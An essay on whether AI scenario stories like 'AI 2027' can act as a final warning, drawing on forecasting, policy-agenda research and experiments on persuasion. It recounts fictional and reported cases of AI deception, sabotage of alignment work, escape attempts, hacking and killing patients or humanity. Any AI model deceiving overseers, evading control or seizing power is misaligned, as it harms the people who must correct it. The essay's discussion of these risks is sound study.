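# AI Scenario Narratives as a Final Warning Before Irreversible Advanced AI

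## The claim that a scenario can serve as a last warning

An AI scenario is a detailed story of one possible future of AI, told as a sequence of events, usually with dates. Some writers on the risks of advanced AI think such a story can prompt the kind of response that normally follows a near-disaster. For example, a near-meltdown at a nuclear reactor can frighten a government into rewriting its safety rules. A vivid enough account of AI escaping human control might frighten governments and companies in the same way before anything has gone badly wrong, while they still have time to prepare.

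In its strongest form, the claim requires a scenario to be right about the kind of danger and roughly right about what helps against it, but not about the year. Suppose a scenario from 2025 puts the loss of human control in 2027, but the danger arrives in 2032. Some readers will have spent the years in between working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), on relations between the United States and China, or on safeguards inside AI companies. That work is still useful in 2032, and they started it sooner than they otherwise would have.

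The argument so far applies to warnings in general. Calling a scenario a *last* warning also requires the premise that advanced AI may leave people no chance to learn from a real accident. A story could easily alarm people in a useful way without being the last warning, if many more were still to come.

### The main example: *AI 2027*

The scenario at the centre of this debate is *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025). The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, published it online on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the project. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, he wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which anticipated American controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs. He wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded a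 policy group in Washington; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who handled the forecasts of computing power and security. Alexander, a widely read blogger, rewrote the drafts. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Lifland said the rewriting was probably responsible for much of the scenario's success.

Most of the story moves month by month. The team wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

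The plot follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as good as human experts at nearly all mental work. By early 2026 its AI models have made its research 50% faster. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal one of the models, which keeps China's national effort, DeepCent, only months behind. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, whose 300,000 copies make a year's worth of progress in AI algorithms every week. Agent-4 is misaligned, which means it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their alignment work, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. DeepCent is two months behind when a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

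In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4, and officials come to rely on the successor's advice. The next two years bring cures for most diseases and a peace deal with China that the two countries' AIs have secretly rigged. In mid-2030, the AI built under the deal kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying, shuts it down and builds more transparent models in its place. These models lead to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work), which stays under the control of a small committee of executives and officials.

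### What the writers wanted

Kokotajlo and colleagues presented this story as a prediction, not an alarm. They state on the website that their goal is predictive accuracy and that the scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation". They invited readers to argue with it and planned thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. In an appendix they add that they disagree with many of the choices people make in both endings, although they think slowing down is better than racing. In July 2026 the same team recommended a course of action in a separate document called Plan A. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, described that document as a wish list rather than another prediction.

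Other remarks by the team come closer to a warning. In their introduction, Kokotajlo and colleagues call it a grave mistake to dismiss talk of superintelligence as hype, deny any wish to hype AI themselves, and describe society as "nowhere near prepared". Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote the scenario partly because people spoke of AI takeover without working through what it would look like, and partly to give critics something definite to dispute. They also chose the form for its effect on a wide audience. He said a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and people are more willing to read it to the end. In *Introducing AI 2027*, his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander hoped the story would make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible, or at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed.

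The scenario is therefore a warning partly because readers treated it as one. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, recommended it in a blurb on the *AI 2027* website as a way to illustrate the possible impact of emerging risks. Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, introduced Kokotajlo on the podcast Interesting Times as "herald of the apocalypse". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that superintelligence could kill everyone, published *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response whose author did not speak for the whole institute. The author's first complaint was that press coverage had buried the main news, which was that the *AI 2027* team saw a strong chance that all humans would be effectively dead within six years.

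What counts as success depends on whether readers treat the scenario as a forecast or a warning. If officials read it, slow down and so avoid the race ending, it has worked as a warning, even though the ending it described did not happen. If the race ending happens as described, the forecast was accurate but the warning failed to prevent it.

### Scenario, forecast and date

A forecast states how likely something is, or when the forecaster expects it. A scenario describes events in more detail, which makes it less likely to be right in full. Lifland acknowledged on AXRP that specific statements are less likely to be true than vague ones but more useful to think with. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI develops in the story. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has only about an 11% chance of getting all ten right. A wrong detail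 is weak evidence against the general course of events, which the team tried hardest to get right.

Writing a story one likely step at a time also tends to make it too smooth. Lifland gave the example of an upheaval with a 3% chance in any given month. A writer who always picks the likeliest next event will leave it out every month, yet the chance of at least one such upheaval over three years is about two in three. The MIRI essayist thinks leaving out such events mostly makes a scenario too fast, because wars, new laws and scandals can delay AI by more than lucky breaks can speed it up.

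The same lopsidedness creates a gap between a forecaster's most likely year and median year, which readers of *AI 2027* often confused. The most likely year is the single year with the highest chance, while the median is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. When long delays are possible, the median falls later, sometimes by years. The MIRI essayist pointed to the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, where predictions for the arrival of AGI peaked around the end of 2027 but had a median of 2031. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2027, as in the scenario's title, but his median had already moved to 2028 by publication. Alexander suggested on Astral Codex Ten that people think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than roughly four in five of the futures the team had in mind.

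All this helps the claim that a scenario can warn usefully with the wrong date, since its authors never expected the date to be exactly right. But the date can still do harm. In the 2020 essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo noted that people who expect AI soon have reason to avoid career plans that take a long time to have an effect. Someone who takes 2027 literally may abandon a ten-year research programme that would have produced results in time. The MIRI essayist, who shares the scenario's pessimism, still wanted some planning for futures where AI arrives slowly. A date that is too early leaves most preparation useful, but it pushes people towards work they can finish quickly.

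### Why anyone would call it final

People usually make dangerous technology safer by studying its failures. That works only if people are still in control after a failure, and a misaligned AI may give no sign of trouble until they no longer are. In AI 2027, the company OpenBrain writes down the goals and rules it wants its models to follow and trains them accordingly, but it has no reliable test of whether the training worked. A model that has absorbed the rules behaves much like one that obeys them for now as a means to something else. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare one of OpenBrain's models, Agent-4, to a chief executive who complies with regulations only as far as he must.

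This is why Kokotajlo's 2020 essay separates the visible takeover from the point of no return, which he defined as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He argued that this day might come years before any visible takeover. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still locked in its laboratory, but nobody knows how to align it, rival groups will soon build their own, and too little time remains to persuade them of the danger. In another, weak AI systems are already making so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In a later review of another of his posts, he wrote that the point of no return would probably precede any acceleration of world economic growth, so faster growth would come too late to serve as a warning.

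*AI 2027* has the same gap in its plot. In the race ending, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future, but the killing doesn't start until mid-2030. Life gets better for most people during the two and a half years in between.

A warning shot is an event that reveals a danger early enough for people to act, without being the catastrophe itself, though usage varies. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, defined the term by an event's effect on governments, AI researchers and other people who matter. The *Warning shot* entry on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, reserves the term for global catastrophes and uses "warning sign" for anything that raises concern, including a very persuasive book. Under those definitions, a scenario could be a warning sign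 but not a warning shot. Writers also use "warning shot" for smaller real incidents, as in Obsolete's *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*, a 2026 newsletter post about what it called OpenAI's "rogue AI hackers".

Some people doubt that a warning shot will come in time, because an AI able to defeat humanity is unlikely to fail if it tries. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says, "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." Any disaster that people survive and learn from would almost certainly involve a much weaker system, and the supplement advises acting on the warnings already available. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* raised the related worry that a very large warning shot might come only after the point of no return.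 A story is attractive as an alternative warning because somebody can write one at any time.

"Final warning" can mean the last warning before the point of no return. It can also mean the last one that people can still act on, which may come much earlier because every response takes time. If the point of no return falls at time T and a response takes time L to carry out, the warning has to arrive before T − L. If T is December 2027 and a US–China agreement with proper verification needs a year, a warning must arrive by December 2026 to produce one. The memo that leaks in October 2027, two months before T, is far too late for the agreement but in time for shutting down Agent-4, which takes a single vote.

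Nobody knows T in advance, so calling a warning "final" is a bold claim in either sense of the word. Anyone who calls a scenario from 2025 the final warning is claiming that nothing later will warn people in time. There may not be a single T. A critic commenting at LessWrong on *The Date of AI Takeover Is Not the Day the AI Takes Over* objected that people lose influence over the future gradually, so any one date is only an approximation. If the critic is right, warnings lose value as the years pass, and none of them is strictly the last. There would still be a case for acting on an early warning, but it would not depend on a deadline.

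### What it means for a warning to work

People say that a scenario "worked" when they mean anything from a large readership to a change in the law. A warning has to achieve five things in turn:

1. Attention: people who could act, or could press others to act, notice it.
2. Belief: they come to think the danger real, or likelier than they had thought.
3. Support for action: they want something done, even at some cost.
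4. A decision: a government, company or other body with the power to act does so.
5. A decision that reduces the danger, since leaders can also respond in ways that leave it untouched or make it worse.

A warning that reaches a president directly may need little public support, but the president still has to notice it, believe it and want to act. From here on, a warning "works" if it reaches the fifth step.

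The leaked memo in *AI 2027* leads to attention, belief, support and a decision, but in the race ending the danger is as great as before. The newspaper story sets off a massive backlash. One American in five names AI as the country's most important problem, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up the joint committee. In the race ending, the committee votes to continue, and OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 just enough to make the warning signs go away, but the model remains misaligned.

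Readers can quickly set a scenario aside. Douthat told Kokotajlo on Interesting Times that the scenario gave him about two hours of dark thoughts before his job and his children demanded his attention and he set it aside. Even real disasters can leave people unconvinced. The LessWrong discussion of convincing warning shots includes a finding that sceptics of AI risk would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.10% to only 0.25% after a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. An EA Forum post, *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, describes how a warning can be reframed or dismissed by opponents, or drowned out by noise, before it registers with the public.

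A scenario can also leave people less prepared. They may become complacent because the danger didn't arrive when predicted, or because the story made it seem like fiction. A scenario may also feed hype, leading people to overestimate how powerful AI is or how soon advanced AI will arrive. That hype benefits those who sell AI and can persuade a government that it has to develop advanced AI first.

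## Whether a story can stand in for a real incident: the arguments

Many people who worry about AI expect governments to do little until an AI causes a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or the September 11 attacks, and some of them hope for one. David Krueger finds that hope grim and thinks the expectation is mistaken. In his August 2026 post *Warning Shots: A Theory*, he argued that governments could act without such a disaster. Mattila describes him in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* as a former Cambridge professor who helped establish the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute. Krueger's new organisation, Evitable, campaigns to end the race to superintelligence.

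### The case for a story

Krueger is hopeful partly because he has watched concern about AI grow for more than 15 years, and very fast since the start of 2026. Job losses could turn voters against AI even if no system ever escaped control. He also thinks most people are inattentive rather than indifferent, so a public statement or a minor incident can change their views.

Krueger's new argument appeals to politicians' self-interest. Before most disasters, politicians could wait because their own lives were not at stake. A single AI accident could kill everyone, including them, and a smaller accident might not come first. Krueger expects leaders who understand this to treat AI as they would a possible war with a rival power. His best comparison is nuclear weapons, whose destructive power governments understood before anyone had detonated one.

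This gives leaders a motive to act on a danger they believe in, but doesn't explain how they would come to believe in it. A reader who replied to the post doubted that logic would be enough, because people hold many of their beliefs for emotional reasons and learn little from abstract predictions. The reader thought a warning had to be visceral but "need not be real", gave *AI 2027* and *Slaughterbots*, a short film about killer drones, as examples, and suggested that somebody make a video game.

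A story has other advantages over a real incident besides being available at any time. No one has to die, and the cause is obvious. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, investigators might never establish that AI had helped, just as scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. A reader of *AI 2027* knows which AI released the biological weapons and why.

A story is much weaker evidence than a real incident, though. An AI is more likely to escape human control if AI is dangerous than if it is safe, so a real escape is evidence of danger. Somebody could write a frightening story either way, so a reader who becomes more worried only because the writing was vivid has made a mistake. But some readers dismiss the danger because they can see no route from a chatbot to a catastrophe. If a story describes a route and its steps survive checking, those readers have a good reason to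 worry more.

A real accident can also teach engineers things that no story could. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of Apollo 1, whose crew of three died in a fire in 1967. NASA's engineers traced the fire to its probable causes, including worn wiring near a leaky coolant line, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. The supplement argues that AI companies can't yet learn this way. When a model misbehaves, they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. If that is right, a real AI incident would frighten people without teaching engineers much, so it would have less of an advantage over a story.

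### Testing the nuclear comparison

Krueger is right that a government can act on a danger that is still theoretical. Governments responded to nuclear weapons before anyone had set one off. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely the work of the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. Roosevelt formed a committee that October, almost six years before the first test explosion.

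However, the letter asked for faster research, not restraint. German scientists might have been doing the same work, and the American effort eventually grew into the programme that built the bombs. That programme was a reasonable precaution against a German bomb, but it also helped to create a world with nuclear weapons, so whether the warning worked depends on which of these dangers it was about. Krueger notes that after the war the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament but disagreed over the details. Those talks began in 1946, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and failed. The nuclear case is therefore a poor precedent for governments holding back a technology, which is what Krueger wants them to do.

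Even experts were slow to accept that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, recounts that Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain one. Three years later Fermi oversaw the first. Most of the world learned that atomic weapons existed from the headlines about Hiroshima. The physicists who persuaded governments before then had measurements to show them. Chemists in Berlin had split uranium in December 1938, and other laboratories repeated the experiment within weeks. People who warn about superintelligence have weaker evidence. Researchers have caught AI models lying and trying to escape, but mostly in artificial tests, and sceptics can reply that the models were playing a role.

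Self-interest can also make frightened leaders go faster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the race to AGI, explains why fear alone may not slow a race. In a simplified version, winning is worth 10 to a government, losing is worth nothing, and a disaster would subtract D from each government's payoff, whoever won. Leading is then worth 10 − D and following −D. The difference is always 10, so a government that comes to fear a bigger disaster has just as much reason to race. If each government also thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's, more fear gives it a reason to speed up. The paper concludes that a warning shot would matter only if it changed the payoffs, for example by leading to laws that make developers liable for the harm they cause.

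The result fails if a government can make the disaster less likely by holding back, as supporters of an international pause believe. It also depends on leaders believing that victory is worth having, which a scenario can challenge directly. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain stays ahead of its Chinese rival, but Americans die along with almost everyone else.

### Why institutions wait for shocks

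People who think a story is not enough often point to Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. Most Americans already knew vaguely about the Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs, and about a Soviet test of a long-range missile that August. But they weren't deeply worried until the satellite went up, even though an American admiral dismissed it as a hunk of iron. Within a year Congress had passed the National Defense Education Act, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled from its pre-launch level.

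Sputnik changed American policy without hurting anyone, so a warning doesn't need victims to be effective. But unlike a story, Sputnik was real, and anyone who doubted it could listen for its radio signal. Like Einstein's letter, it also led the United States to develop technology faster.

The best-known theory of why governments act when they do comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. As Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains, Kingdon described three "streams" that usually run separately: problems competing for officials' attention, policy proposals worked out by experts, and politics, which includes elections, lobbying and the public mood. A proposal gets onto the government's agenda when the three come together in a brief "policy window". People who miss a window must wait for another, according to a passage from Kingdon in the textbook chapter *Policy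 Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*. With advanced AI, the point of no return could come before another window opens.

Kingdon thought that problems usually need a push to get noticed, and he called the push a focusing event. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, compare his loose definition with a stricter one by Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters. For Kingdon, a focusing event could be a crisis, a policymaker's personal experience or "a powerful symbol that catches on". Birkland's potential focusing event has to meet several conditions:

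- It is sudden and relatively rare.
- It does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm.
- The harm is concentrated on a particular place or community, or could be.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same moment.

*AI 2027* could qualify as a symbol under Kingdon's definition. In *Focussing Events*, Marc Hudson's examples include disasters, scandals, and a book or film that everyone is talking about. The scenario does not meet Birkland's definition because, although it reveals a possible future harm, readers came to it at different times and the harm it describes falls on the whole world.

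Something can fail Birkland's test and still have influence. DeLeo and colleagues applied the test to COVID-19 and found that the pandemic failed too, because it built up gradually, experts had expected something like it, and it struck everywhere. The pandemic still had a profound effect on what Congress and the press discussed, but by 2021 the researchers had found little learning that would help with similar hazards.

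A more serious problem for stories is that governments respond less even to real harm when people can't see it. In *After Disaster*, Birkland contrasts two American accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill did highly visible damage, and public outrage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The effects of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident were harder to see, opinion on nuclear power was already polarised, and fewer concrete changes followed. The harm in a scenario is even harder to see, since it hasn't happened.

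Attention does not guarantee action either. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings, which dominate the news but seldom change the law, partly because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. Birkland (1998) found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that interest groups often work to expand or contain an issue after such an event. An AI company that wanted to contain the issue would find a story easier to dismiss than a real incident such as an oil spill.

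The same research suggests a more modest use for scenarios. Single events seldom open a policy window, which tends to open as experience of a problem accumulates. A story could add to that experience without being decisive. It could also help fill the policy stream, because officials who want to act during a brief window need a ready proposal. A scenario in which people avert the catastrophe has to describe what they did, so readers can start debating the details before any incident happens.

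### Real events do not interpret themselves

All this assumes that people would recognise a real warning when they saw one. Several writers who take AI risk seriously doubt it.

Writing about Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible happens in a near miss, so people can disagree about whether it was a narrow escape or a minor bug. Some people cite the close calls of the Cold War to show how near the world came to nuclear war, while others reply that no city was destroyed, so the danger must have been exaggerated. An AI's first attempts at deception will probably be clumsy and easy to laugh at. Microsoft patched Sydney, and people turned its threats into jokes and songs.

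Gwern's argument is about near misses, but an incident that kills people may not convince the public either. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI that runs equipment in intensive care units and decides that costs and suffering would be lower if the patients were dead. Several thousand die. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has moved on, and some people are debating whether those patients should have been kept alive. Elmore compares the hope that a disaster will rally support for AI safety to waiting for the cavalry. In her view, a disaster will help campaigners only to the extent that they have prepared people to understand it.

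Yudkowsky's argument is about what people think others will do. He describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks the students feared looking foolish more than they doubted the smoke. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

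Yudkowsky concluded that AGI would have no fire alarm, because experts could always dispute what any particular advance meant. A scenario is even easier to dispute, but it might still serve part of an alarm's purpose. A senator who knows that colleagues have read the same story can mention AI takeover with less risk of sounding ridiculous, because the idea is already familiar. This requires the story to be widely known, and people to know that it is. A senator who was fully convinced in private would still be in the position of the student in the smoke experiment, sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

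MIRI argues in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an unprepared world can't make good use of a warning. Before COVID-19, some biosecurity experts were already worried about research that makes viruses more dangerous. Many people suspected that the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, which might have seemed the perfect reason to ban the riskiest work, but as of August 2025 such research continued around the world with few restrictions. The supplement also cites the September 11 attacks, which did bring a drastic response. American officials who already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government used the attacks to do so, although Iraq had little to do with them.

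People who have prepared for a shock can steer the response to it in directions that the facts hardly support. The supplement expresses hope that politicians might use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. But others will be prepared too. The supplement also describes a scenario in which AI companies respond to an AI-assisted bioweapon by asking to build a better AI for defence.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), a post in the newsletter Digital Spirits, asks why politicians were alarmed when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but not by similar incidents over the previous nine months. It tentatively answers that this incident made a good story and that a company with authority had stressed its importance. The post calls warning shots "engineered, human creations". If so, real and invented incidents differ less than they seem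 to, since both need somebody to tell them well.

### Whether this counts for or against stories

If people understand an incident only through ideas they already have, stories can supply those ideas before the incident happens. Elmore describes her reaction to ChatGPT this way. She had thought for years about what it would mean for a computer to talk, so when one did, she changed career and founded PauseAI US within months. She compares her earlier thinking to a row of dominoes that ChatGPT knocked over. Someone who hadn't done that thinking might have been just as surprised but done nothing.

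A comment under Yudkowsky's essay similarly argues that people leave the building when a fire alarm sounds partly because teachers have drilled them to since childhood. In the same way, somebody who has read the scene in *AI 2027* where researchers find signs of sabotage might take a similar report from a real laboratory more seriously. That person would also know to ask, for example, whether the company had retrained the model or merely made the warning signs disappear.

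International relations scholars J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave propose that people process fiction partly as if they were witnessing the events, and later use these "synthetic experiences" to interpret real ones. *The Good Guys Win* (Griffin, 2018) argues that Ronald Reagan used novels in this way. In *Popular Culture Matters*, a symposium that discusses the theory (Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues, 2019), Valerie Hudson objected that a story helps to persuade other people only if they know it too. In 2003 the Pentagon had to hold a special showing of *The Battle of Algiers*, a film about an insurgency, because so few officers knew it. Hudson also doubted that researchers could isolate one story's influence from that of the many contradictory stories a person knows.

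Elmore would rather teach people a general view of the danger than a particular scenario. She accepts that a concrete story can help people see how losing control of AI could happen. But readers easily mistake it for a prediction and then look out for the wrong thing. Someone whose whole idea of AI risk comes from *AI 2027* might watch for a secret superhuman model and ignore a hospital system that kills patients to save money.

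Governments have planned too narrowly around particular scenarios for other dangers. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes how an influenza pandemic topped the United Kingdom's national risk register from 2008 to 2020. The resulting plans failed to anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as COVID-19. In the United States, 12 of the government's 15 national emergency planning scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed what it prepared to do.

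Their remedy is to use more stories and choose them deliberately. For each broad danger, such as loss of control or AI-assisted cyberattacks, they pick three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm. Planners then write a scenario for each of the eight possible combinations. These scenarios are less gripping than *AI 2027*, so planners may need a different kind of scenario from the one that first catches a politician's attention. Planners can also do without a plot. In a 2026 *Q&A*, researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) describe a framework for monitoring the risk of losing control of AI and reporting warning shots to policymakers before the point of no return.

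Elmore's objection is strongest against a single famous story. It also rests on the assumption that the public could instead gain a sound general understanding of AI risk. Someone who reads one scenario and draws a somewhat narrow lesson from it may still be better prepared than someone who reads nothing.

### What a dated warning is worth

Whether to publish a dated scenario also depends on what happens if the date is wrong. Suppose a scenario warns that dangerous AI will arrive by a certain year, and the chance that it does is p. In that case, the warning raises the chance of adequate preparation by g percentage points. If AI arrives later, the warning lowers that chance by c points, because people have lost trust in such warnings. The expected value of the warning, in percentage points, is

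p × g − (1 − p) × c

The warning breaks even when p = c / (g + c). The table is only an illustration, with p fixed at 40%, g fixed at 5 points, and c varying.

| If AI arrives after the date | c | Value of the warning | Warning pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers lose a little trust | 2 | +0.8 | 29% |
| Readers lose a lot of trust | 5 | −1.0 | 50% |
| No later warning exists for readers to distrust | 0 | +2.0 | 0% |
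| Useful groundwork outweighs the lost trust | −1 | +2.6 | pays at any p |

The first two rows differ only in how much a missed date reduces trust, and that difference is enough to make a worthwhile warning harmful. In the third row, the warning really is the last. Lost trust does damage by making people ignore later warnings, so if there are none, it does no damage and warning is always worthwhile. The argument therefore depends heavily on the word "final", because a writer who believes the warning is final has no reason to worry about credibility.

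Nobody can know that a warning is the last. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) studied how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, for example through the spread of hardware or the release of dangerous models. Barnett concluded that it may be impossible to know when the point of no return arrives, and therefore recommended acting early. That is a good reason to warn people soon, but not to treat the harm c as zero. This harm matters only if AI arrives after the warning's date, and each extra year leaves more time for somebody to issue another warning. The warning is therefore least likely to be the last in the case where c matters. Even a last warning could do some harm if readers relaxed when the year passed and AI had not arrived.

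However, a writer need not be certain that no other warning would come in the meantime if AI arrived late. With c at 5 points, a one-in-three chance of that is enough for the warning to break even, and a writer could reasonably believe the chance is that high. The formula also leaves out some harms. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing AI risk, raises the possibility of a regulator greatly overestimating the chance or severity of a catastrophe. If a government delayed useful AI for that reason, people would go without its benefits for longer, whether or not they trusted the next warning.

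The last row of the table covers preparation that stays useful after the date has passed. Suppose the work the story prompted still adds 3 points when AI arrives late, while lost trust takes away 2. Then c is −1, and the warning helps whether AI arrives on time or late. This depends largely on what readers do in response. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented computers. Officials can ask today who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether the law would let that agency order a shutdown, and the answers would be as useful in 2032 as in 2027.

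In a small pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities against a range of AI crises. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the methods they tried for setting priorities. The ratings were preliminary and mostly the team's own. The team also judged that governments could seldom assemble such capabilities during a crisis unless they had prepared beforehand. A government that built them because of *AI 2027* would still have them if 2027 passed without incident.

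## Experiments on how stories change beliefs, intentions and behaviour

Experiments can test some of these claims about stories. Researchers choose people at random to read a story, give the rest something else, and compare their answers. Most experiments measure belief and support for action, two of the five steps a warning must complete. They provide little evidence about whether a story would attract attention, because researchers usually pay people to read it, and none about what a government would decide.

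### Making a distant danger feel close

People learn from experience, but they can't prevent a disaster they have already lived through. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a story could have some of the same effects as experience. Their program asks people about their lives, then uses AI to write the opening of a story in which something goes wrong for them. Each person continues writing the story for about six minutes. When they pause, the program suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

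One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding. Some participants wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut the grants that train specialists. The other experiment, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. In both experiments, some people instead read a short story on the same topic written by experts, and others used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

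The table shows how much people who wrote about the policy topic differed from each comparison group, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A rise of 0.36 SD would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 64th percentile.

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the short story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
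| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the short story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Closeness is how clearly people can imagine the problem affecting them and how relevant it feels to their lives. It is related to belief, but people can feel closer to a danger without thinking it more likely. The policy questions measured support, for example by asking how much the government should spend.

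The program made both dangers feel closer by almost the same amount, but clearly changed policy attitudes only on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people already had firm opinions about science funding. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security over the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of people's views on it. In the science experiment, the attitudes of people who knew little about the topic moved by 0.32 SD compared with the short story, while those of better-informed people hardly changed. The explanation is plausible but not proven, because the team did not control how settled opinions were and asked different policy questions in the two experiments.

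A scenario writer can therefore expect to make a danger feel real more reliably than to win support for action against it. The result may also mean that scenarios have more effect when they come early. When *AI 2027* came out, AI takeover was a new idea to many people, as satellite security was to these participants. As AI becomes an ordinary political issue, opinions about it will probably harden, and later stories may change them less.

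However, *AI 2027* is more like the short story than the program, because everyone reads the same text and it is about other people. Subtracting one row of the table from another gives a rough estimate of the short stories' effect compared with unrelated writing. They raised closeness by about 0.44 SD for science funding and 0.52 SD for satellites, but policy attitudes changed little or not at all (−0.06 and +0.13 SD). The satellite story, which uses a hypothetical attack scenario from a NATO workshop, is the most similar to an AI scenario in these experiments, and it seems to have increased closeness much more than support.

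Closeness also doesn't fully explain why the program raised support for satellite security so much. Each extra SD of closeness went with 0.62 SD more support, so a rise of 0.38 SD in closeness would account for about 0.24 SD, less than half of the 0.54 SD in the table. Some of the rest may have come from learning how things work, since about a third of the favourable comments on the satellite task concerned people's hidden dependence on satellites, for instance for card payments. A scenario that teaches readers how a danger would affect them may win more support than one that only frightens them.

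The unfavourable comments in the satellite experiment are also relevant to scenario writers. Of the 78 substantive complaints, 29 were about plausibility, and one participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Other people became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. *AI 2027* has the opposite weakness, because its plot depends on a policy decision but hardly includes the reader's own life.

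Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the same method could make an invented danger feel close. If a government used how close a danger felt to decide which risks deserved attention, its decisions would depend on who told the most persuasive stories.

### Sympathy without support

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026), a climate experiment with 1,654 American parents, found an even wider gap between feeling and support. Some parents read a factual report describing two versions of 2050, one where society had acted on climate change and one where it had not. Others read about the same two futures in letters that an AI had written as a stranger living in 2050, or as the parent's own child.

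Both kinds of letter increased empathy with people living in 2050, by 0.63 points for the stranger's letters and 0.54 for the child's. Neither increased support for a package of climate policies. The letters changed support by −0.01 and −0.05 points on a seven-point scale, and the margins of error rule out a gain of more than about 0.2. Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Letter readers were three or four percentage points more likely to do so, which could be due to chance.

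This was a demanding comparison because the report contained the same information as the letters. Telling it as a personal story added no measurable support, but learning about climate change may still affect support. The equivalent test for *AI 2027* would compare it with a plain report making the same forecasts and arguments.

### Experiments on warnings about AI

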